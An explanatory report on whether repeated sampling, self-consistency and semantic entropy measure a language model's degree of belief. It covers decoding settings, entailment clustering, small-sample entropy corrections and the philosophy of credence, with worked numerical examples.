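# Semantic Entropy and Repeated Sampling as Measures of a Language Model's Credence

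## What does a language model output, and what is a credence?

Self-consistency and semantic entropy are methods for estimating how reliable a large language model's answer is. A large language model is a neural network that generates text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In both methods, a researcher asks the model one question many times, groups the answers that agree in meaning, and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates the reasoning with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. If a model answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 independent trials, a researcher might infer that it is about 95% confident in that answer. If it answers Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the researcher might put its confidence in Fincher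 at around 40%.

Engineers can use such counts to catch errors without settling what the counts measure. If answers that vary from trial to trial are wrong more often, the variation is a useful warning, even if the system has no beliefs. Reading the 95% as the model's own confidence also assumes that the count measures a credence, which is the philosophers' term for a degree of belief. To judge that assumption, we need to know what a model outputs and what a credence is.

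### From next-token probabilities to an answer

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and estimates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The model learns to make these estimates by training on a large amount of text. During training, a formula penalises the model for giving too little probability to the token that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside the network) to reduce the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true.

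To produce an answer, a program draws one token in a lottery weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. In Keeling and Street's example, the first draw after "Who directed Fight Club?" might give "David", and the next, with "David" now part of the input, "Fincher". The probability of a whole answer $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to a prompt $q$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

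$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If "David" has probability 0.6, and "Fincher" has probability 0.9 after "David", the two-token answer has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Longer answers can have very small probabilities. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a combined probability of about 0.000014, so a low probability for a long sentence may reflect little more than its length. Because the numbers get so small, programs usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

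A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities that its weights assign to token sequences after a given prompt. The decoding settings determine how the program draws from this distribution, and the user can change them.

One such setting is temperature. Before a model gives probabilities it computes a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits $x_k$ into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to 1, and the temperature $T$ divides every logit on the way:

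$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

A temperature of 1, the usual value in training, leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even.

Top-p sampling discards unlikely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as nucleus sampling. At each step, the program keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. The table shows both settings applied to a made-up vocabulary of three tokens that might follow "The cat sat on the", with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

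| Setting | mat | chair | train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 0.5, no cut-off | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2, no cut-off | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |

Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p to fix two problems with generated text, not to preserve information about the model's probabilities. First, when they sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, the text became nonsensical. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. Second, when they searched for the most probable continuation instead, the text repeated itself in loops.

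### Post-training and chain of thought

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, so it may well follow a question with another question, as a page of quiz questions would. Developers therefore train most models further before releasing them to the public. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests with good responses. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects human preferences between responses. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note that such training tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. After this further training, a model's probabilities are therefore no longer simply estimates of how existing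 text continues.

Many models now also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to train so-called reasoning models to produce thousands of tokens of it. People dispute whether "reasoning" is the right word. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training explicitly rewards a correct final answer and not the validity of the steps.

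Chain of thought complicates the question of how probable an answer is. Suppose that half of a model's chains on some problem contain the same slip in arithmetic, and that each chain, once written, makes its own conclusion 99% likely. Then the model gives its final answer a probability of 0.99 in every single run, although the right answer turns up in only about half of them. The overall probability of an answer $a$ is a sum over every possible chain $c$:

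$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_c P(c \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, c)$$

There are too many chains to add up, but sampling complete responses and counting how often each answer appears is a practical way to estimate the sum.

### Entropy, calibration and AUROC

Shannon entropy compresses a whole distribution into one number for how spread out it is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely answers give 1 bit, and a single certain answer gives 0. The 40–35–25 split over three directors gives 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options, while a 95–5 split between two names gives 0.29. One can compute entropy over the next token, as Grünefeld and colleagues do at each step of a chain of thought, or over the meanings of whole answers, which is called semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*,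 a post by the Oxford machine-learning group OATML, explains why meanings are preferable to wordings. Entropy over wordings can be high because a model phrases one answer in many ways or because it gives many different answers. Neither version of entropy depends on which answer is true, so a model that returned "Sofia Coppola" every time would have an entropy of zero whether or not that was the right answer.

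A model is calibrated if 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 90% are correct, and likewise at every other level. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but that replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. Their RLHF-trained models looked badly calibrated at first, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. These models date from 2022, and they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

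A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping to identify its mistakes. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and assigns 60% confidence to every answer, it is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of how well a score distinguishes them is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers have 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged but ruin any calibration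 they had.

### Asking the model directly

Repeated sampling has two main alternatives, both of which ask the model about its answer. One is verbalised confidence, which the model states in its text as a probability or a phrase. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to answer a question such as 952 − 55 with "897" and then give a confidence such as "61%". The confidence figures used in training came from GPT-3's measured accuracy on each type of problem. They acknowledge that an easy problem like 10 × 10 could therefore be given a low figure, because most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model.

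Kadavath and colleagues measure P(True) by giving a model a prompt that contains a question (who was the first president of the United States?), a proposed answer (George Washington), and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model gives to option (A), and this number never appears in the text. On the model's own answers, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated until the researchers put worked examples in the prompt.

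Kadavath and colleagues write that if P(True) does better than chance, and especially if it is calibrated, it indicates whether the model "believes" a response is valid. Lin and colleagues are more cautious, because a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without having that person's beliefs. The two groups differ partly over what counts as a belief.

### What a credence is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* starts from the observation that people believe some things more strongly than others. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 that it will. A credence is about a proposition, which is true or false in each possibility under consideration. "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "*Fight Club* is a film by Fincher" are different strings of words, but for present purposes they express the same proposition.

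On the standard view, a person's credences in mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case ought to sum to 1, but people can break this norm. Betting shows why that might be a mistake. By a simple rule, a credence of 0.75 in a proposition makes it acceptable to pay 75 dollars for a bet that returns 100 dollars if the proposition is true. A person who also has a credence of 0.30 in its negation will pay 30 dollars for the opposite bet. She then spends 105 dollars and gets back 100, whether or not the proposition is true.

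Philosophers and economists disagree about what a credence is. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes that the café has some and the office has none. For a mentalist, this belief is a psychological state that helps to cause the walk, and it is as real as an electron, which nobody observes directly either. For a behaviourist, the belief is just a convenient way to re-describe Franz's pattern of choices. The behaviourists' best-known tool comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. He proved that if a person's preferences among actions meet certain consistency conditions, we can represent that person as maximising expected utility (the value of outcomes weighted by their probability) with a unique set of credences. Behaviourists take these credences to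 be part of a description of the person's preferences, not something further in the person's head.

Someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may be nearly certain of a proposition and still refuse a cheap bet on it, which is a problem for any simple link between credence and choice. A mentalist can say that her credence is high and that her dislike of betting masks it, while a behaviourist has to look for it in her other choices. Dietrich and List side with the mentalists and object mainly that behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived, so the pots are their evidence and ancient life is their subject. A language model's answers might likewise be evidence of a credence without being one. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it in this mentalist sense.

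### Ignorance and chance

Answers can vary for reasons other than doubt. The standard distinction is between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, since no further information or training would let a model improve on a forecast of 50% heads. Someone who cannot remember whether a past toss came up heads may also say 50%, but their uncertainty is epistemic because checking the record would resolve it.

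With language models, aleatoric uncertainty also covers questions that have several good answers. For example, one task in Lin and colleagues' test is to name any prime number below 208, and a model could give a different correct answer each time. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) makes the same point about ambiguous questions, where a model may have the knowledge and still produce several valid responses.

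Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic (ignorance) or aleatoric (chance) depends on how the problem is described. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks random until one knows the coin's exact physical state, and then the uncertainty turns out to have been ignorance. For language models, *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* treats a flat output distribution on a hard question as epistemic, because the model lacks the answer. Grünefeld and colleagues class the entropy of the next-token distribution as aleatoric, because it comes from a single setting of the weights and they define epistemic uncertainty as the variation in a prediction across different possible settings. The spread in one model's answers may therefore count as ignorance or as chance depending on the framework, and the label alone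 cannot show that the model is in doubt.

### Text and propositions

A token probability is a model's estimate of how likely a token is to come next in a text. After the words "Ptolemy taught that the Sun goes around the", a good language model gives "Earth" a high probability, but this isn't confidence in Ptolemy's astronomy. Token probabilities seem closer to credences when the text is a direct question, since the likely continuation is often the true answer. Even then, Lin and colleagues argue, the probabilities of a model like GPT-3 express uncertainty over ways of wording a claim. If a claim has many paraphrases, the model may give each of them a low probability, whereas a person who thinks that a vaccine will probably work is confident in that claim however it is worded.

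Adding up the probabilities of all the paraphrases of an answer would remove the effect of wording, but the total would still be the probability that the model produces text with that meaning, given a particular prompt and decoding settings. A credence is a degree of belief that a proposition is true, and showing that the two numbers should be equal takes further argument.

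## How are self-consistency and semantic entropy computed?

Suppose a researcher asks a language model ten times for the capital of Australia. The model answers "Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once. These are five different wordings, with "Canberra" and "Sydney" tied as the most common. If the researcher groups answers that mean the same thing, only three different answers remain, and Canberra is the most common, with six of the ten.

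To compute self-consistency or semantic entropy, a program samples several answers and sorts them into semantic classes, which are sets of answers that it treats as meaning the same thing. The clustering rule is the procedure for deciding which answers belong together. The program then estimates the probability of each class and reduces these probabilities to a single score. The answer frequency of a class is the share of sampled answers in it, here 0.6 for Canberra. It estimates how likely the model is to give an answer with that meaning, for a given prompt, decoding settings and clustering rule. The answer distribution consists of the probabilities of all the classes.

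### Where the methods came from

Researchers at Google devised self-consistency to get more right answers out of a model, not to measure uncertainty. At the time, programs usually generated a chain of thought by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step and so gives one chain per question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains instead and took a majority vote over the final answers. If $a_i$ is the answer at the end of chain $i$, and $m$ is the number of chains, the winner is

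$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if chain $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several routes to its correct answer, whereas mistaken routes are less likely to end in the same place. With PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

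Wang and colleagues note that the share of chains that agree with the winning answer is highly correlated with accuracy. They suggest using this share to estimate the model's uncertainty, which is the use of self-consistency relevant to this report.

Voting requires a program to recognise when two answers are the same. This is easy for arithmetic, because the prompt leads the model to finish with "The answer is" and a script picks out the next number. Wang and colleagues limited the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but thought it could work for open-ended text with a good way to tell whether two answers agree.

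Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and three colleagues at OATML published a revised version in *Nature*, which added a procedure for longer passages and a variant that needs only the text of the answers. Manakul, Liusie and Gales had published another method, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. As McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, SelfCheckGPT draws one response to be checked and several more for comparison, then assesses how consistent each sentence of the first response is with each of the others. It therefore scores each sentence, while semantic entropy gives one score for the whole question.

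### Sampling and sorting the answers

In the *Nature* experiments, the researchers prompted the model to answer in a single brief but complete sentence, sampled ten answers at temperature 1, and computed the entropy from those ten. They used a top-p of 0.9 and limited each token to the 50 most likely candidates. Kuhn and colleagues had found a temperature of 0.5 best for catching errors. The researchers also generated an eleventh answer at a temperature of 0.1, which they treated as the model's best attempt and checked for correctness.

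A second program then checks whether the answers entail each other. One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "The capital is Canberra" entails "The capital is an Australian city", but not the other way around, so the two statements don't mean the same thing. The program puts two answers in the same class only if each entails the other. It has to read each answer together with the question, because the word "Canberra" isn't a statement by itself.

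Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa for this step, a fairly small language model that other researchers had trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. For the sentence-length answers in the *Nature* paper, OATML instead prompted GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to assign the same three labels, after finding that its labels agreed well with human raters' judgements.

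Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the program doesn't need to compare them all. It puts the first answer in a class, then compares each new answer with one member of each existing class until it finds a match. If none matches, the new answer starts another class. For the ten answers about Australia, this takes between 12 and 22 comparisons, each in both directions, depending on the order of the answers. The shortcut assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This is true of meaning itself, but an imperfect judge's matches may not be transitive, and then the classes may also depend on the order.

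The table sets out which program does what.

| Step | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generate answers | Language model and sampling program, 40 chains | Language model and sampling program, 10 answers |
| Compare them | Script that extracts the final answer | DeBERTa or GPT-3.5 |
| Form classes | Exact match | Loop over the entailment judgements |
| Estimate probabilities | Count | Count, or sum of sequence probabilities |
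| Reduce to a score | Share of the largest class | Shannon entropy |

The model under study generates the answers and, in one version of semantic entropy, also supplies their token probabilities. Other programs do everything else. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists sameness in meaning as "externally defined". OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computing as answering the question once, even though about five answers are usually enough.

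### From classes to probabilities

In principle, the probability of a class $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of every token sequence $s$ that expresses its meaning:

$$P(c \mid q) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid q)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Grouping the first two answers, which mean the same thing, gives a class with a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.

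Nobody can list every sentence that means Paris, so a program has to work with the sentences that it happened to sample. If it has access to the model's token probabilities, it can use them as weights. Longer sentences then cause trouble, because their probabilities are so small that they would count for almost nothing beside a one-word answer with the same meaning. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean:

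$$\tilde P(s \mid q) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(s_i \mid q, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. If every token has a probability of 0.8, the sentence now gets a weight of 0.8, however long it is. These weights can add up to more than 1, so the program divides each class's total by the total for all classes:

$$\hat P(c \mid q) = \frac{\sum_{s \in c}\tilde P(s \mid q)}{\sum_{s}\tilde P(s \mid q)}$$

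Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of the result:

$$SE(q) = -\sum_c \hat P(c \mid q)\,\ln \hat P(c \mid q)$$

Length normalisation amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. OATML concedes that the normalisation has little theoretical justification, though it has had some empirical success. After normalisation, $\hat P$ no longer estimates how often the model would give each answer, because a geometric mean of token probabilities isn't the probability of a sentence.

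McCabe and colleagues' sum runs over every sampled answer, including repeats of the same sentence. This overcounts common sentences, because they appear often in the sample and carry a large weight each time. If the five wordings about Australia had weights equal to their frequencies, the sum would give Canberra 0.58, Sydney 0.38 and Melbourne 0.04, instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Counting each distinct sentence once avoids the problem.

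The discrete version of semantic entropy does without these weights. It uses the answer frequency:

$$\hat P(c \mid q) = \frac{n_c}{N}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of sampled answers in the class and $N$ is the total. OATML introduced it because GPT-4 did not reveal its token probabilities at the time. In the terms of Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, it is a black-box method, which needs only text, while the version with sequence probabilities is white-box.

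For the ten answers about Australia, the discrete calculation is short. The frequencies of the three classes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

If the program had treated the five wordings as five different answers, the entropy would have been 1.50 nats. Of that, 0.60 would have come from the model's choice among three ways of saying Canberra. Self-consistency uses the same three frequencies but reports only the largest, 0.6.

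Counting samples seems to lose little compared with weighting them by their probabilities. McCabe and colleagues found that the two versions of semantic entropy gave almost identical class probabilities on average, although weighting helped when a very rare answer appeared in a small sample. Wang and colleagues similarly found that on GSM8K, a plain vote got 74.4% right and a vote weighted by length-normalised probabilities got 74.1%, because the chains had such similar weights. Weighting by unnormalised probabilities lowered accuracy to 59.9%.

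The entropy formula changed between the 2023 and 2024 papers, so their scores are not on the same scale. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues averaged $-\ln P(c)$ over the distinct classes found, which gives Melbourne, with one answer, as much influence as Canberra, with six. On the example, this yields 1.34 nats instead of 0.90. They described the estimate as unbiased, but it isn't. An average over sampled answers would be unbiased if the class probabilities were known, because common classes come up more often in the sample. The 2024 formula weights each class by its probability, and OATML reports that this gave much better results.

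### Splitting long texts into claims

Two biographies of the same person each make dozens of claims and may agree on some but not others, so it makes little sense to ask whether they mean the same thing. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't help much either. OATML found that a model might write about the person's family in one attempt and their profession in the next. That variation reflects the order in which the model presents facts rather than doubt about any of them.

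The *Nature* paper therefore turns each claim into questions. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and then had a language model break the text into 150 factual claims. For a claim such as "She studied chemistry at Leeds", a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer, such as "What subject did she study?", and GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The program computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions. A claim gets a high score if the answers tend to disagree with it or with each other.

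A short answer such as "chemistry" doesn't entail the full claim, since it leaves out Leeds. For this task the researchers therefore loosened the clustering rule so that two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase like "not available" or "unknown", the program set the entropy to its maximum. Otherwise, a model that repeatedly replied that the information was not available could have looked perfectly certain.

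Each claim therefore needs 18 new answers, for a total of 2,700 across the 21 biographies. The researchers agreed in every case with how the language model had split up the text, but they say the questions were not always well targeted and were the main source of errors. A question may be too broad. For example, "What did she do in her twenties?" has many true answers, so the spread of answers to it is weak evidence about the claim.

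### Why ten answers underestimate entropy

Small samples make a model look more certain than it is, on average, whether we measure entropy or the frequency of the top answer. Suppose a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, so its true entropy is 0.69 nats. If we sample the model twice, the samples will agree half the time, for an estimated entropy of 0, and differ half the time, for an estimate of 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value. The frequency of the top answer is 1 when the samples agree and 0.5 when they differ, so it averages 0.75 instead of 0.5.

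The problem shrinks as the sample grows but gets worse when there are many possible answers, because the sample misses some of them and the formula gives those a probability of zero. McCabe and colleagues work through a case in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With five possible meanings, the rarest has a probability of about 0.09, so we should expect it to appear less than once in ten answers. Using sequence probabilities doesn't solve the problem, since an answer that was never sampled adds nothing to the sum.

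Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to catch. If many species turn up only once, there are probably more that nobody has caught yet. McCabe and colleagues borrow this idea to estimate what they call the semantic alphabet size, which is the number of semantic classes that the model could produce for a question, including any that the sample missed. Let $k$ be the number of classes found, $n$ the number of answers and $f_1$ the number of classes with only one answer. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

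$$|\hat S| = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}.$$

In the Canberra example, $k$ is 3, $n$ is 10 and only Melbourne appears once, so the estimate is 30/9, or about 3.3 classes. Coverage is the ratio $k/|\hat S|$, here 0.9.

This 0.9 can be interpreted in two ways. In Good's work, the share of singletons in a sample, $f_1/n$, estimates the probability that the next observation will belong to a new class. McCabe and colleagues read it as the share of classes that the sample missed. The two quantities are equal if all classes are equally likely, but missed classes tend to be rare, so there could be many more of them than the formula suggests.

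The formula also can't be used when all ten answers differ, because its denominator is then zero. In that case, McCabe and colleagues use a different estimate of the number of classes, based on the entailment model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no classifications. This method treats the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between answers that more probably entail each other, and computes roughly how many separate groups the network contains. In all other cases, their "hybrid" estimator uses the larger of the two estimates.

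They then use the coverage $\hat C$ to correct the entropy, with a formula that the statisticians Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen devised for measuring ecological diversity:

$$\hat H = -\sum_{c} \frac{\hat C \hat p_c \ln(\hat C \hat p_c)}{1 - (1 - \hat C \hat p_c)^n}$$

Multiplying each frequency $\hat p_c$ by the coverage sets some probability aside for classes that the sample missed. The denominator is the probability that a class of that size appears at least once in $n$ answers, and dividing by it gives extra weight to rare classes, which stand in for others like them that did not turn up. In the Canberra example, the adjusted frequencies are 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. The denominator is close to 1 for Canberra but only 0.61 for Melbourne, so Melbourne's term rises from 0.23 to 0.35. The corrected entropy is 1.06 nats, up from 0.90. (The hybrid version gives the same figure if the entailment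 model's probabilities are all 0 or 1.)

To test the correction, McCabe and colleagues compared the entropy computed from ten answers with the entropy from 100 answers to the same question. They used five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets. The hybrid estimator had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The improvement was largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that can have up to 15 reference answers. There the error fell from 1.64–2.04, depending on the model, to 0.69–0.83. On HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it fell from 0.09–0.68 to 0.06–0.45.

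The true entropy is unknown, so this test shows only that the corrected figure is closer to what a much larger sample would give. The correction can also be too large. On three questions, one of the models gave a very rare answer within its first ten attempts, and the estimator wrongly allowed for many more. Nor does the correction fix errors in the semantic classes. If the clustering rule splits one meaning into two, the measured entropy may already be too high, and the correction will raise it further.

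### Choosing a score

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) divide each of these methods into an operator, which compares the answers in pairs, and an aggregator, which turns the comparisons into a number. They argue that researchers have put most of their effort into aggregators, although the operator matters more. Still, the choice of aggregator can change which of two questions looks more uncertain.

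| How ten answers divide | Top frequency | Entropy (nats) | Number of classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 4 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 3 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |

The even split between two answers is the most uncertain case in the table when measured by top frequency. Its entropy, however, is lower than that of the case in which seven answers agree and the other three all differ. Both rankings are valid. Top frequency depends only on the share of samples that give the most common answer, so it's the natural choice for deciding whether to trust that answer. Entropy also depends on how the remaining answers are divided, and it is higher when they differ from one another.

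A simpler measure is the number of classes. Kuhn and colleagues found that ten answers to a trivia question fell into an average of 1.89 classes when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. They considered the count a reasonable measure of uncertainty, though entropy did better. In McCabe and colleagues' experiments, however, their hybrid estimate of the number of classes flagged wrong answers better than entropy did.

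All three scores require a program to classify any two answers as either the same or different. Suppose a model is asked where Australia's Parliament House is, and half its answers are "Canberra" and half are "the Australian Capital Territory". The entropy is 0 if the program puts them in one class and 0.69 nats if it puts them in two. Neither figure seems right for answers that differ mostly in precision.

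Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, allows for degrees of similarity. It arranges the similarities between all pairs of answers in a matrix, scaled so that its eigenvalues (numbers that summarise the matrix's structure) are non-negative and add up to 1. It then puts the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ into the entropy formula in place of probabilities:

$$VNE = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

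This is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics. For two equally common answers with a similarity of $s$, the simplest such matrix has eigenvalues of $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is 0 when $s$ is 1, and 0.69 when $s$ is 0, which is also the value for two separate classes. If "Canberra" and "the Australian Capital Territory" have a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.56. For the ten answers about the capital, with a similarity of 1 within each class and 0 between classes, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy equals the ordinary semantic entropy of 0.90.

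Computing the similarities requires more choices. In the version that McCabe and colleagues ran, an entailment model classifies each pair of answers in both directions, and the pair scores 1 for each entailment, 0.5 for each neutral label and 0 for each contradiction. A function called the heat kernel then spreads similarity through the network, so that two answers can count as related because both resemble a third. A parameter controls how far the similarity spreads, and McCabe and colleagues set it to 0.3, the default that Nikitin and colleagues had recommended. McCabe and colleagues found that kernel language entropy was among the best methods for catching errors, but harder to interpret than a count of classes.

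Every entropy in this family depends only on the probabilities in the distribution, not on which answer has which probability. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1 has a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats, and so does a model that gives Sydney 0.9 and Canberra 0.1. This may not matter much for flagging unreliable answers, since the score is only supposed to show that the answers vary. But nobody could tell from the entropy which answer a model favours. A credence concerns one particular proposition, so if repeated sampling measures credences at all, the candidates are the frequencies of the individual classes, such as 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne.

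## Does sampling read out the model's distribution or impose a procedure on it?

If a model answers "Canberra" in six of ten trials, that frequency depends on the chosen temperature and top-p as well as the model's weights. At a different temperature, we might have expected eight such answers, or five. On one view, the right settings reveal probabilities that the model already has, while on another, every choice of settings helps create the spread that we measure.

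### Sampling as a readout

A forward pass runs the network once over the text so far and gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Apart from small rounding differences between computers, the same weights and text always give the same probabilities. Since the weights fix the next-token probabilities after every possible text, they also fix the probability of every complete answer.

Chance enters only when the program draws a token. Suppose the program draws each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it, which requires a temperature of 1 and no cut-off such as top-p. An answer with a probability of 0.6 will then turn up in 60% of trials in the long run. Sampling in this way is a Monte Carlo method, which averages random draws to estimate a quantity that would take too long to compute exactly. The estimate for any class picked in advance is unbiased, meaning that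 it is correct on average. If the true probability is 0.6, a single estimate is typically off by about 0.15 with ten trials and about 0.05 with a hundred.

Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, prove a version of this for answers that come after other text. They ask a language model, as a stand-in for a shopper, whether it would buy Pampers, Huggies or neither. One response might begin "I would choose to buy Pampers" and another "Based on the information provided, I would choose Huggies", so the brand can appear in different places. Sun and Zhang find the first token that settles the choice, which they call the pivot token, and record the model's probabilities for the alternatives at that point. They prove that these probabilities, averaged over all possible responses, equal the long-run frequencies of the choices. Given the words before the pivot, the chance of getting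 Huggies is its probability at the pivot, and averaging over everything the model might have written first gives the overall chance. The proof assumes sampling at a temperature of 1 from the full vocabulary.

Sun and Zhang call the probabilities at the pivot "model belief", but their theorem is only about how tokens are distributed, so it would also hold for a program that picked brands at random from a table.

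### How the settings change the spread

Keeling and Street argue that if a language model has credences, they are presumably encoded in its weights. But the user chooses the temperature, and each temperature produces a different answer distribution from the same weights, so the answer frequencies at an arbitrary temperature can't be a reliable guide to the credences. Top-p raises the same problem. When it is close to 0, the program keeps only the most likely token at each step, so the answers are almost perfectly consistent whatever the model's probabilities were.

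Suppose we ask a model for Australia's capital in one word, each city is a single token, and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so they add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 0.46, so Canberra's new probability is 0.36/0.46, or about 0.78.

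| Setting | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Temperature 0.5, no cut-off | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Temperature 2, no cut-off | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who reads the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence could report 47%, 60%, 67%, 78% or 100% for the same weights and the same question.

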